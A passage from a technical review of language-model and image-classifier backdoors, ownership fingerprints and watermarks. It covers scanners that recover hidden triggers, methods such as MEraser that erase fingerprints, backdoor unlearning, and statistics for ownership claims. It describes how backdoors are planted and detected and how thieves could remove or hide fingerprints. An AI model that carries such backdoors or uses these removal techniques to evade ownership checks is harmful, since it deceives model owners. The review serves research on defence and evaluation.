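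A thief who already has a good guess at the trigger is more likely to find it. In *What the Model Cannot See* (2026), a greedy search never recovered the true trigger of a backdoored language model, but scoring a list of 192 candidates ranked the true trigger first for every suspect model.

### Searching for the answer instead

BAIT, the scanner that Shen and colleagues built after these failures, searches for the hidden answer and ignores the trigger. If a model has learned to write "animal cruelty is a normal and acceptable practice" when it sees a trigger, it has also learned to follow "animal" with "cruelty", then "is", and so on. When someone adds the first word of the answer to an ordinary prompt, the model tends to write the rest without the trigger.

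Let Q(t) be the average probability that the model gives token t of the hidden answer after the tokens before it, whatever the prompt. Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound:

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m))/(|V| − 1)]

Here ε is the share of training examples that contain the backdoor, m is the length of the answer and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The average probability that the model gives the full correct answer is α for backdoored examples and β for ordinary ones. The last term in the denominator stands for ordinary text that happens to follow the same words. Dividing by the vocabulary size makes this term tiny, so ε almost cancels out and even a rare backdoor leaves a strong signal. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound is at least 0.78 for every token after the first.

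BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary to 20 ordinary prompts as the first token of the answer and lets the model continue. The first token of a hidden answer leads to the same continuation for every prompt, while most other tokens lead to continuations that vary with the prompt. BAIT scores each continuation by the average probability of its tokens. In the tests that Reese and colleagues describe, it flagged a model if the score exceeded 0.9.

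Twenty prompts give only a rough estimate of each token's probability. One test model had the hidden answer "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". With twenty prompts, the estimated probability after "We" was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are", so always choosing the most likely token produced a harmless sentence about web developers. With 300 or more prompts, the estimate for "have" rose to 0.68. BAIT therefore looks one step ahead from several candidates when no token is clearly the most likely, and abandons a continuation when the probabilities are spread very widely.

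BAIT's area under the ROC curve averaged 0.98 across 153 models and six kinds of attack. It needs the output token probabilities but not the model's parameters. Its main assumption is that every triggered prompt gets the same answer, which is true for IF-SFT and UTF but not for HashChain. BAIT would also have nothing to complete if the response were only one token long. Shen and colleagues tested it on malicious backdoors, so how well it finds fingerprints is still unknown.

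### Reading triggers out of the model's memory

A second kind of scanner, like Dehydra, recovers training data that the model has retained. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) give a model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue from there, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.

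The scanner then collects strings that recur in this output and tests each as a possible trigger x in front of a few ordinary prompts. It prefers strings with a low value of

γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div

The weights γ, δ and ζ balance three signs of a trigger. L_attn measures how much the model draws on x when it processes the rest of the prompt, and is low if the trigger makes the prompt irrelevant. L_ent is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step. L_div is low when the model's normal answer becomes improbable. The scanner then checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

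Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed sentence, and the scanner found a working trigger in 36 of these. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. They also ran BAIT on three model families, where it detected 43% to 92% of the fixed-sentence backdoors and their scanner detected 67% to 100%. BAIT often chose a harmless string that scored higher than the correct one.

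The recovered trigger doesn't have to match the original exactly to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a saboteur could train the model to ignore inexact triggers, as SEW did for watermarks in small text classifiers.

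A fingerprint may be harder to find this way than a malicious backdoor. The scanner depends on one trigger recurring in many training examples, but HashChain uses a handful of unrelated questions with no common string. Triggers based on meaning cause a similar problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled freely from the model had anything to do with it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers by working back from the backdoor's behaviour using the model's internal features. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

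### MEraser: erasing a fingerprint without finding it

MEraser, by Zhang and colleagues, describes a way to erase fingerprints without searching for the trigger. It is based on the premise that most backdoor fingerprints rely on overfitting. The owner trains the model on a few prompts until it reproduces the response exactly, and the association between prompt and response may break if the model learns many conflicting associations.

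MEraser takes its idea from SEAM but limits how much the model forgets, because Zhang and colleagues argue that a language model would not recover from SEAM's complete forgetting. It first fine-tunes the model on 300 conversations in several languages with mismatched prompts and answers. It then fine-tunes on 600 ordinary conversations to restore the model's quality. Both stages train only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to the model.

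Zhang and colleagues tested IF-SFT, UTF and HashChain on three models with seven billion parameters each. All nine combinations of model and fingerprint went from 100% of the prompts working to 0%, and stayed there after the second stage. The table gives perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Each entry lists the value for the fingerprinted model, then after the first stage, then after the second:

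| Model | IF-SFT | UTF | HashChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.80 / 17.33 / 7.31 | 9.31 / 5.35 / 4.48 | 6.71 / 5.53 / 4.65 |
| Mistral | 4.09 / 15.85 / 6.87 | 5.01 / 8.01 / 4.12 | 5.11 / 5.87 / 4.00 |
| AmberChat | 4.26 / 25.2 / 9.10 | 7.62 / 8.08 / 5.01 | 9.10 / 6.07 / 4.91 |

Removing the UTF and HashChain fingerprints lowered the models' perplexity, probably because adding them had harmed the models. IF-SFT was much harder to remove cleanly, and perplexity rose by 52% on Llama 2 and more than doubled on AmberChat. Zhang and colleagues say the final values closely approach those of the fingerprinted models, but that overstates the result for IF-SFT.

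Benchmark accuracy also drops somewhat. The paper's threat model requires the thief to keep more than 90% of the model's accuracy. On Mistral with UTF, accuracy fell from 48.1% to 40.3% on one logical inference test and from 44.8% to 39.7% on a harder version. Both drops are too large to meet that requirement, although three other tests met it.

Simpler methods did surprisingly well against some of the fingerprints. These are the shares of prompts that still worked on Llama 2:

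| Method | IF-SFT | UTF | HashChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 ordinary conversations | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on 6,000 ordinary conversations | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Pruning, four variants | 50–100% | 0–81% | 30–70% |
| Merging with a mathematics model | 0% | 0% | More than half |
| MEraser | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Merging averages the parameters of two related models, here in proportions between 4:6 and 6:4. It erased IF-SFT and UTF and lowered perplexity, while fine-tuning on 300 ordinary conversations erased HashChain. A thief who didn't know which scheme was used might remove any of the three by merging the model and then fine-tuning it, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that combination. MEraser's advantage is that one procedure worked on every fingerprint.

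Zhang and colleagues adjusted the first stage to how robust each fingerprint was, running it for 5 to 50 epochs with learning rates that varied tenfold. A thief who didn't have the prompts couldn't test whether they still worked, and so would have to choose the strongest setting and accept more damage. Increasing the data from 100 to 200 mismatched conversations reduced the share of IF-SFT's prompts that still worked from about 40% to about 14%.

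Zhang and colleagues also trained the first-stage adapter on a model without a fingerprint and added it to fingerprinted copies. Adding it removed most fingerprints without further training, but in one case 37.5% of UTF's prompts still worked.

### Unlearning one backdoor can remove others

MEraser disturbs the model broadly. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied a more precise intervention in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They planted several backdoors in the same model, trained it to ignore one trigger, and checked how this affected the others.

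Each of the eight triggers consists of three rare words, such as "Toska Meraki Tartle". The effects fall into four types:

| Type | What the trigger does |
|---|---|
| Language | Switches the text to French or to German |
| Sentiment | Makes the text describe something positive or negative |
| Letter case | Puts everything in capitals or in lower case |
| Fixed sentence | Produces "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE" |

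Bouger and colleagues used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3 and Gaperon models with 1 and 8 billion each. Gaperon's developers had already planted French and German backdoors during its original training, so Bouger and colleagues added only the other six to it. They added backdoors by training each model for 50 more steps on web text, with 1% of the examples in each batch devoted to each backdoor.

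To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for another 20 steps on fresh web text. In 1% of the examples they inserted the backdoor's trigger but left the original continuation in place, so the model learned to continue as if the trigger weren't there. Each step used 1,024 examples, so only about 200 examples contained the trigger, but the training used about 84 million tokens in total. A control model received the same training without triggers.

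In the larger Llama model, all eight backdoors survived the control run, so simple forgetting doesn't explain the results. Removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either letter-case backdoor. Most of these effects worked in both directions. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which was added later, also weakened the two from the original training.

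This cost little in quality. On three standard benchmarks, no model scored more than 0.7 points below its control after a removal.

### Measuring how similar two removals are

Bouger and colleagues suspected that one removal spreads to another backdoor when both require similar changes inside the model. They measure this with the Cross Activation Shift Distance, or CASD. For each component ℓ of the network, they compare its activations before and after a removal, on texts that end with a given trigger, and average the difference. This gives a profile d̄ of how much each component shifted. The distance between removals i and j is

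CASD = Σₗ |d̄ᵢ(ℓ) − d̄ⱼ(ℓ)|

In an invented model with three components, removing the French backdoor shifts the components by 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02 on texts that contain the French trigger. If removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.25, 0.12 and 0.02 on the same texts, the distance between the two sets of shifts is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.07, and the French backdoor may well disappear too. If removing the Bob backdoor shifts them by 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30, the distance is 0.61, and the French backdoor will probably remain.

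The rank correlation between this distance and a backdoor's remaining success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models, and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. The relationship looks like a threshold. As the distance shrinks, a backdoor keeps working almost perfectly, then fails abruptly. For the French backdoor in the larger Llama model, every removal attempt that suppressed the backdoor ended with a distance below 300.

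CASD measures how far each component moved but not in which direction, so two very different changes can look alike. The correlation also includes many points from the same training runs, in which both quantities tend to fall together. A thief can't use CASD as a gauge, because it requires the backdoor's trigger and a model from which someone has already removed that backdoor.

### Fixed sentences resist

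The fixed-sentence backdoors behaved differently from the others in all the models. In the larger Llama model, removing a language, sentiment or letter-case backdoor had little effect on the Bob and Alice backdoors, whose average success rate stayed near 100%. But removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism, which removing the other backdoors doesn't change enough.

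Like a backdoor, a typical ownership fingerprint pairs a secret prompt with a fixed response. Bouger and colleagues propose that someone who suspects a hidden backdoor could plant new ones and then remove them, hoping that this also removes the hidden one. Someone who stole a model could try the same against its fingerprint, but these results suggest that planting and removing a language or letter-case backdoor would usually fail. Planting a fixed sentence might work better, although removing Bob did not affect Alice to the same degree that removing Alice affected Bob.

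This is an inference, because the study didn't test ownership fingerprints. It used several hundred training examples for each backdoor, and all but one test used a single form of trigger, whereas fingerprints often have about ten prompts of varied form. The model may partly have learned to ignore any group of three rare words. In the one test with a different form, ten owl emojis triggered the positive-sentiment backdoor. Removing that backdoor still noticeably affected the French one, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the positive-sentiment one.

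MEraser erased fixed responses, so some kinds of retraining can remove them. Its mismatched conversations weaken the model's tendency to give a sensible answer to any prompt, and they do far more temporary damage than 20 training steps on web text.

Knowing where a model detects a trigger may not help a thief remove the fingerprint more precisely. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that switch the output language and found internal features that separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Switching off the features in the attention and feed-forward layers rarely stopped the backdoor. Switching off features in the residual stream, which carries information between layers, was more effective.

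### Hiding a fingerprint without removing it

A thief who runs a stolen model as a service can leave the fingerprint in place and block its response from reaching the owner. Nasery and colleagues tested ten published fingerprints against a thief who has the model's parameters and knows the fingerprinting method but not the secret prompts. They found four common weaknesses: owners often look for an exact response, the model is unusually confident when it gives that response, many of the prompts look unnatural, and some schemes leave statistical traces in ordinary answers. Attacks that exploited these weaknesses made 94% to 100% of the owner's queries fail for nine fingerprints and 65% for the tenth, with little loss of quality for ordinary users.

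An owner can defend against some of these attacks by accepting the fingerprint response anywhere in the model's answer, or by looking for a single keyword, but these looser tests produce more accidental matches. Nasery and colleagues found that stronger attacks defeated them too.

Other designs try to make the prompts less conspicuous. *CTCC* (2025) spreads the trigger over several turns of a conversation. It considers thieves who fine-tune, merge or prune the model or filter its inputs, but doesn't list deliberate unlearning. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) searches for prompts to which the model already responds in a distinctive way, rather than planting a trigger. Attackers who knew those prompts could evade the test completely, but the test still detected nearly all the copies when attackers knew only the general method.

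### ForgetMark: a fingerprint of missing answers

*ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with the one behind MEraser, uses unlearning as the ownership mark. The owner makes the model forget its usual answers to a secret set of ordinary questions, and later checks whether a suspect model has forgotten the same answers. This leaves no fixed response for a thief to find or suppress.

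An assistant model first writes 500 short questions with specific answers. The owner puts each to the model three times and keeps the 100 questions that it answers most confidently. For each question k with original answer v, the owner then trains a LoRA adapter to minimise

γ·E[log p(v | k)] − α·E[log p(y | x)]

The first term lowers the probability of the original answers. The second, which covers 900 ordinary prompts x with answers y, preserves the model's other behavior, and γ and α set the balance. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this training reduced the average probability of the confidently given answers from 0.66 to about 10⁻¹⁷.

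The test then counts missing answers. If the suspect service reveals probabilities, a question counts as a match when the original answer has a probability below 0.001. If the service returns only text, a question counts as a match when the reply shares almost no words with the original answer. All the marked models scored 100% on both versions of the test. Average accuracy on 18 tasks fell from 64.0% to 63.1%, or to 59.3% when Xu and colleagues used 200 questions.

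A missing answer is weaker evidence than a strange one, because an unrelated model may also fail to give the expected answer. Choosing confident answers reduces this risk, and an unrelated Llama model gave them an average probability of 0.38. Xu and colleagues set the thresholds so that other models produced almost no false matches, but a much weaker model than those they checked could lack many of the same answers.

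ForgetMark survived merging better than two ordinary fingerprints, IF-SFT and HashChain. Xu and colleagues merged a marked Mistral model with the instruction-tuned version of Mistral. In a simple weighted merge where the marked model contributed 30%, ForgetMark scored 89% and the other two scored 0%. When the marked model contributed 10%, ForgetMark fell to 2%. With a second merging method, which resolves conflicts between the two models' changes, ForgetMark scored 100% at every ratio.

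Further training is a bigger threat, because the model gradually relearns what it forgot. These are the results for the same Mistral model after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations:

| Training steps | Matches from probabilities | Matches from text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 82% |
| 5,000 | 61% | 55% |
| 20,000 | 23% | 18% |

Even 23 matches in 100 could support a claim of ownership if unmarked models produce almost none. But a thief who doesn't know the questions can still lower the number of matches by training the model on ordinary data for long enough.

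Xu and colleagues cite MEraser but don't test against it, and its effect is hard to predict. MEraser's training on mismatched conversations would probably make the forgotten answers even less likely, which would count as a stronger mark in this test. Its recovery stage would have the opposite effect, because it trains the model to give sensible answers again.

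## How a robustness claim should be tested

SEW and class-feature watermarks both did well in their designers' own tests, but they faced different attacks, so the results can't be compared fairly. Even papers that run the same attack can reach different conclusions, because they let the thief lose different amounts of accuracy, require different numbers of matches as proof, or use different networks.

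### What recent papers test

*DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen et al., 2025) tests its watermark against a long list of attacks. Each of the watermark's keys is a single picture made from four shrunken training images, each from a different class. For CIFAR-10, the classes are airplane, cat, horse and truck, and the model learns to label the combination "frog". Anyone who extracts the model has to teach the copy those four classes, so the copy tends to pick up the watermark too. An extra loss term brings the model's outputs for keys and ordinary frogs closer together. The owner keeps the 2,000 keys that work best on a trial copy and that an unmarked model gets wrong, and claims ownership if a suspect model gives the watermark's label for more than 20% of them.

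The tests include many kinds of extraction, fine-tuning, pruning, storing the parameters at lower precision, and transferring the model to a new task. None of these attacks searches the model for its keys. In the closest test, a thief already knows how the owner builds the keys. The thief makes similar pictures from randomly chosen classes, gives them random labels, and trains an extracted copy of a CIFAR-10 model on them. More than 40% of the real keys still worked afterwards. When the thief also knew the four source classes, 27.1% still worked, which was enough to claim ownership.

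A search is unlikely to give a thief anything more useful than that, so the result is encouraging for DeepTracer. But it covers only one unlearning method, used on an extracted copy. Dehydra also removed watermarks most easily when their keys shared one target class, as DeepTracer's do.

The table compares the tests in three recent papers:

| Test | DeepTracer (2025) | Class-feature watermarks (2025) | SEW (2026) |
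|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a pattern, then unlearning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Class-wise sample recovery | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning or pruning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model extraction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Removal from an extracted copy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacker who knows the design | Yes | No | Only by adding noise to inputs |

The difference arises partly because the two teams assumed different thieves. Yang and colleagues mainly worry about customers who can only send queries. Qiu and colleagues want to protect models whose parameters are public, and they leave out extraction because they think it would take the thief too many resources. Both choices are reasonable, but if an owner sells access to a model and its parameters later leak, the owner needs protection against both kinds of thief.

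Studies that run many attacks against many schemes are less likely to miss a scheme's weak point. Two examples are the stress test by Lukas and colleagues and *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2022), where a trigger set is a set of keys. Qiu and colleagues cite both to support the view that existing black-box watermarks can't withstand the range of known attacks. Both studies appeared before Dehydra and WRK, so even a scheme that did well in them would need new tests.

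Their results can also be hard to carry over to a new setup. Lukas and colleagues reported that one attack removed every watermark they tested when the thief had a third of the training data. It combines extraction with transfer learning, which starts from an already trained network, and label smoothing, which trains the copy towards less confident answers. Lu and colleagues ran this combined attack on three CIFAR-10 watermarks with the same share of data. Each entry gives clean accuracy and then the share of keys still working, converted back from rescaled scores:

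| Watermark | Decision threshold | Before the attack | Combined attack | Dehydra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 47.0% | 94.1% / 100% | 78.5% / 29% | 94.0% / 3% |
| EWE | 4.5% | 94.0% / 100% | 78.9% / 0% | 93.2% / 3% |
| AFS | 21.0% | 93.0% / 100% | 78.5% / 21% | 92.8% / 22% |

The combined attack lowered accuracy by about 15 points, so it would have failed on all three under Lukas and colleagues' limit of five points.

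Surprisingly, Dehydra left more of the AFS keys working when it had more training data, which a test with a single amount of data would miss. With 2% of the training data, 12% of the keys still worked and the model was 88.1% accurate. With a third of the data, accuracy rose to 92.8%, but 22% of the keys worked, just over the threshold. Lu and colleagues write that Dehydra removes the watermark at every data ratio, but their own figure for AFS contradicts this. AFS keys carry their true labels, so a thief who restores the model's accuracy probably restores some of the matches too.

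### How much accuracy may the thief lose?

Whether Dehydra defeated all ten watermarks on CIFAR-10 depends on how much accuracy loss the test allows. Lu and colleagues use a 90% rule, while Lukas and colleagues use a five-point limit. Lu and colleagues describe the five-point limit as "a maximum 5% utility loss", which could mean a loss of five percentage points or of 5% of the original accuracy. For a model that starts at 94% accuracy, the minimum would be 89% under the first reading and 89.3% under the second.

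These are Dehydra's five largest losses when the thief has 1,000 labelled images:

| Watermark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost | Share of original lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | 93.9% | 86.0% | 7.9 | 8.4% |
| Mark | 94.0% | 88.5% | 5.5 | 5.9% |
| AFS | 93.0% | 88.1% | 4.9 | 5.3% |
| EW | 92.9% | 88.2% | 4.7 | 5.1% |
| Piracy | 93.3% | 91.4% | 1.9 | 2.0% |

The other five models lost at most 1.1 points. All ten removals therefore count under the 90% rule, eight under the five-point rule and six under the 5% rule. EW misses the 5% limit by about 0.05 points, which is within the rounding of the published figures, so the count under that rule could be seven.

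The same rescoring works for the other two thieves that Lu and colleagues consider:

| Thief's data | Watermarks attacked | Removed, keeping 90% | Removed, losing at most 5 points | Removed, losing at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 labelled images | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 2,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-100 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| None | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The second row has eight removals where Lu and colleagues count nine, because the EW model narrowly misses their own 90% rule. If the thief has some images, all five fixed-class watermarks count as removed under every rule. The results for the non-fixed-class watermarks depend on the rule, so the claim that Dehydra removes those is weaker.

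The 90% rule allows a larger loss than the five-point rule only when the model's original accuracy is above 50%. It allows a loss of 9.4 points from a model with 94% accuracy, but only 5.1 points from one with 50.7%, the accuracy of DeepTracer's CIFAR-100 model. Readers can apply whichever rule they prefer if a paper publishes the accuracy before and after each attack.

Claims that a watermark survived should also require a minimum accuracy for the copy, because an inaccurate copy isn't worth stealing. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the thief had no images and trained a generator to produce the queries. The CIFAR-10 copy matched 97.15% of the keys but classified only 16.69% of ordinary images correctly. Their ImageNet copies matched over 99% of the keys but were only 18% to 20% accurate.

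Copies that a thief could use are better evidence. One CIFAR-10 copy with a different architecture (DenseNet161) reached 83.3% accuracy, compared with the original's 85.7%, and matched 42.3% of the keys. DeepTracer passes its ownership test on this copy too, but by a much smaller margin than the scores near 100% suggest.

### Low scores that still prove ownership

An attack can destroy most of a watermark and still leave enough of it to identify the model. After WRK, 7.64% of MEA-Defender's keys worked, but Xiao and colleagues found that unmarked models matched only 0.96%. Suppose an owner sends 100 keys and gets eight matches. If an unmarked model matches each key with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least eight matches is

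P(X ≥ 8) = Σₖ₌₈¹⁰⁰ C(100, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k keys out of 100. With p = 0.0096, the probability is about 6 in a million. The same calculation for Blend, with ten matches and an unmarked rate of 1.53%, gives between 3 and 4 in a million. A thief who stopped trying to remove the watermark once its accuracy fell below 10% could still lose the ownership dispute.

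These tiny probabilities are correct only if p is right for the suspect model. Yang and colleagues also tested MEA-Defender's keys on an unmarked CIFAR-10 model that used a different network, and measured a match rate of 2.01%.

Training methods matter as well. CutMix, a common technique for improving image classifiers, pastes part of one training picture into another. An ordinary unmarked model matched 0.06% of DeepTracer's keys, but one trained with CutMix matched 4.5%. MEA-Defender also builds its keys by combining images from two classes, so CutMix might raise its match rate too. The last row shows what would happen if it rose to the same level:

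| Match rate of unmarked models | Chance of at least 8 matches in 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.96% | About 6 in a million |
| 2.01% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 4.50% | About 1 in 12 |

Honest developers may also watermark their own models. Yang and colleagues trained a model with a variant of DeepTracer that used different source classes and a different target class. It matched 7.64% of the original DeepTracer keys, although it was unrelated to the model those keys were meant to protect.

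The keys may not be independent, either. MEA-Defender's keys all come from the same two source classes and lead to the same target, so a model that happens to match one is more likely to match others. Take a hypothetical extreme in which the 100 keys are 25 groups of four near-duplicates, and each group matches or fails together. Eight matches would then require only two matching groups, which would happen by chance about once in 42 tests even at the 0.96% rate.

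The risk of a false accusation also grows with the number of suspects. Even if the figure of 6 in a million were exactly right, an owner who tests 1,000 innocent services would have about a 0.6% chance of falsely accusing at least one.

Yang and colleagues make the same independence assumption in their argument for DeepTracer. They assume that an unmarked ten-class model matches each of the 2,000 keys with probability 10%, and conclude that it would practically never reach the 20% threshold. Under those assumptions, even a score of 14% would occur less than once in ten million tests, so a 20% threshold would miss many stolen models. If the keys tend to match together, the calculation can't justify either threshold. Measuring how scores vary across many independently trained models is safer, because those scores already reflect any dependence between keys.

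WRK clearly weakens the MEA-Defender watermark. To tell whether it also defeats the ownership test, we would need measurements from a wider range of unmarked models than Xiao and colleagues report.

### Does Dehydra remove EW?

Lu and colleagues report that Dehydra removed the EW watermark from a CIFAR-10 model and left about 7% of its keys working. When Qiu and colleagues ran Dehydra on EW for the same task, 88.67% of the keys still worked. The choice of threshold cannot explain this difference. Unfamiliarity with the attack probably doesn't explain it either, since the two papers share two authors.

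The table covers EW and three other non-fixed-class watermarks that both teams tested. Each result gives the change in clean accuracy and then the share of keys still working:

| Watermark | Lu and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Qiu and colleagues, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| EW | 92.9% → 88.2%; 7% | 92.9% → 92.0%; 89% |
| Mark | 94.0% → 88.5%; 9% | 92.8% → 92.3%; 93% |
| Adi | 93.9% → 86.0%; 13% | 92.5% → 92.4%; 15% |
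| AFS | 93.0% → 88.1%; 12% | 92.8% → 92.0%; 9% |

The most visible difference is the network. When Lu and colleagues also attacked EW on two other networks and datasets, 8% and 20% of the keys survived. The resistance Qiu and colleagues found may be specific to VGG16 or to how they trained the watermark. EW takes a normally trained model, exponentially weights its parameters and then fine-tunes it on the keys. Qiu and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs for every scheme, while Lu and colleagues followed each scheme's own specifications. This difference could affect how firmly the model learns the keys.

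Dehydra may also have misclassified EW and Mark as fixed-class watermarks. Lu and colleagues used ResNet-18 models to tune the noise behind this decision, raising it until the target class clearly stood out. The same noise level might cause errors on VGG16. When they forced this misclassification on Adi, the model kept 92.0% accuracy and nearly all the keys, much like the VGG16 results for EW and Mark.

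But this mistake can't explain the whole table. On VGG16, Dehydra erased most of Adi's and AFS's keys with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas on ResNet-18 removing the same watermarks lowered accuracy by 7.9 and 4.9 points. Using more clean images than Lu and colleagues' 1,000 could explain the better accuracy on VGG16. Qiu and colleagues say they ran the attacks with the original code's default parameters, but the data could still have differed. The number of runs matters less here, since the result for EW varied by only about half a point across their three runs.

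The two teams could settle the question by exchanging models and attack code. If EW survives on the VGG16 model whichever code they use, the cause lies in the model, and training EW on both networks with both recipes would narrow it down. If the outcome changes with the code, they should compare the data and the class that Dehydra selected. Until somebody does this, neither paper's result is good evidence of whether EW would survive on a third network.

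### A test protocol

A convincing robustness test would include these steps:

1. State what the thief has. That means access to the parameters or only to answers, the number of images, their source, and whether they have correct labels. Repeat the attack with several amounts of data, since the AFS result shows that more data can leave more keys working.

2. Run at least one search for a pattern, one attack that recovers whole samples, and one that doesn't recover anything, such as WRK. Choose the settings and the stopping point without looking at the watermark accuracy, because a thief can't see it. Include a watermark that the attack should remove, to check that the attack works in the new setup. Qiu and colleagues did this by attacking their patch both with and without SEW's extra training. Comparison watermarks also have to work before the attack. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments,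 the EWE model matched only 19.44% of its keys before anyone had stolen it, so its low scores on extracted copies say little about how well EWE survives theft.

3. Let one attacker know everything about the design except the secret keys, and adapt the attack to it. For DeepTracer, this attacker could make pictures from every combination of four classes. CIFAR-10 has only 210 such combinations, so keeping the right one secret offers limited protection.

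4. Extract a copy and then try to remove the watermark from it. The thief can also extract a second copy from the first. Yang and colleagues tried this with a different network and method at the second step, and 89.3% of the keys still worked. Accuracy had fallen from 85.7% to 70.8%, however, so a thief would have little use for that copy. A designer who doesn't claim resistance to extraction can skip this step but should say so.

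5. Plot clean accuracy against watermark accuracy throughout the attack. Xiao and colleagues publish such curves, in which Neural Cleanse and adversarial training make quick progress at first and then stall with more than 35% of the keys working. A curve lets readers apply any accuracy rule and see whether a slightly stronger attack would have succeeded. The thief can't pick the best point on the curve without the keys, so the paper should also mark the stopping point chosen in advance.

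6. Measure false claims on independently trained models that vary in architecture, data and training method, including some that carry other people's watermarks. Don't use the model that helped to select the keys. Yang and colleagues keep only keys that one unmarked model gets wrong, so that model necessarily scores 0%. The number of models matters too. Twenty models without a false claim show only that the rate is below about 14%, with 95% confidence, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300. That is feasible for small image classifiers. For large models, an owner would have to rely mostly on models that other people have trained.

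7. Repeat the whole experiment with new keys and newly trained models, and report how much the results vary. Running the attack again on one model shows only part of the variation. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, SEAM left an average of 22.9% of EWE's keys working, with a spread of about 13 points in either direction. A single run could have made the same attack look nearly successful or quite weak.
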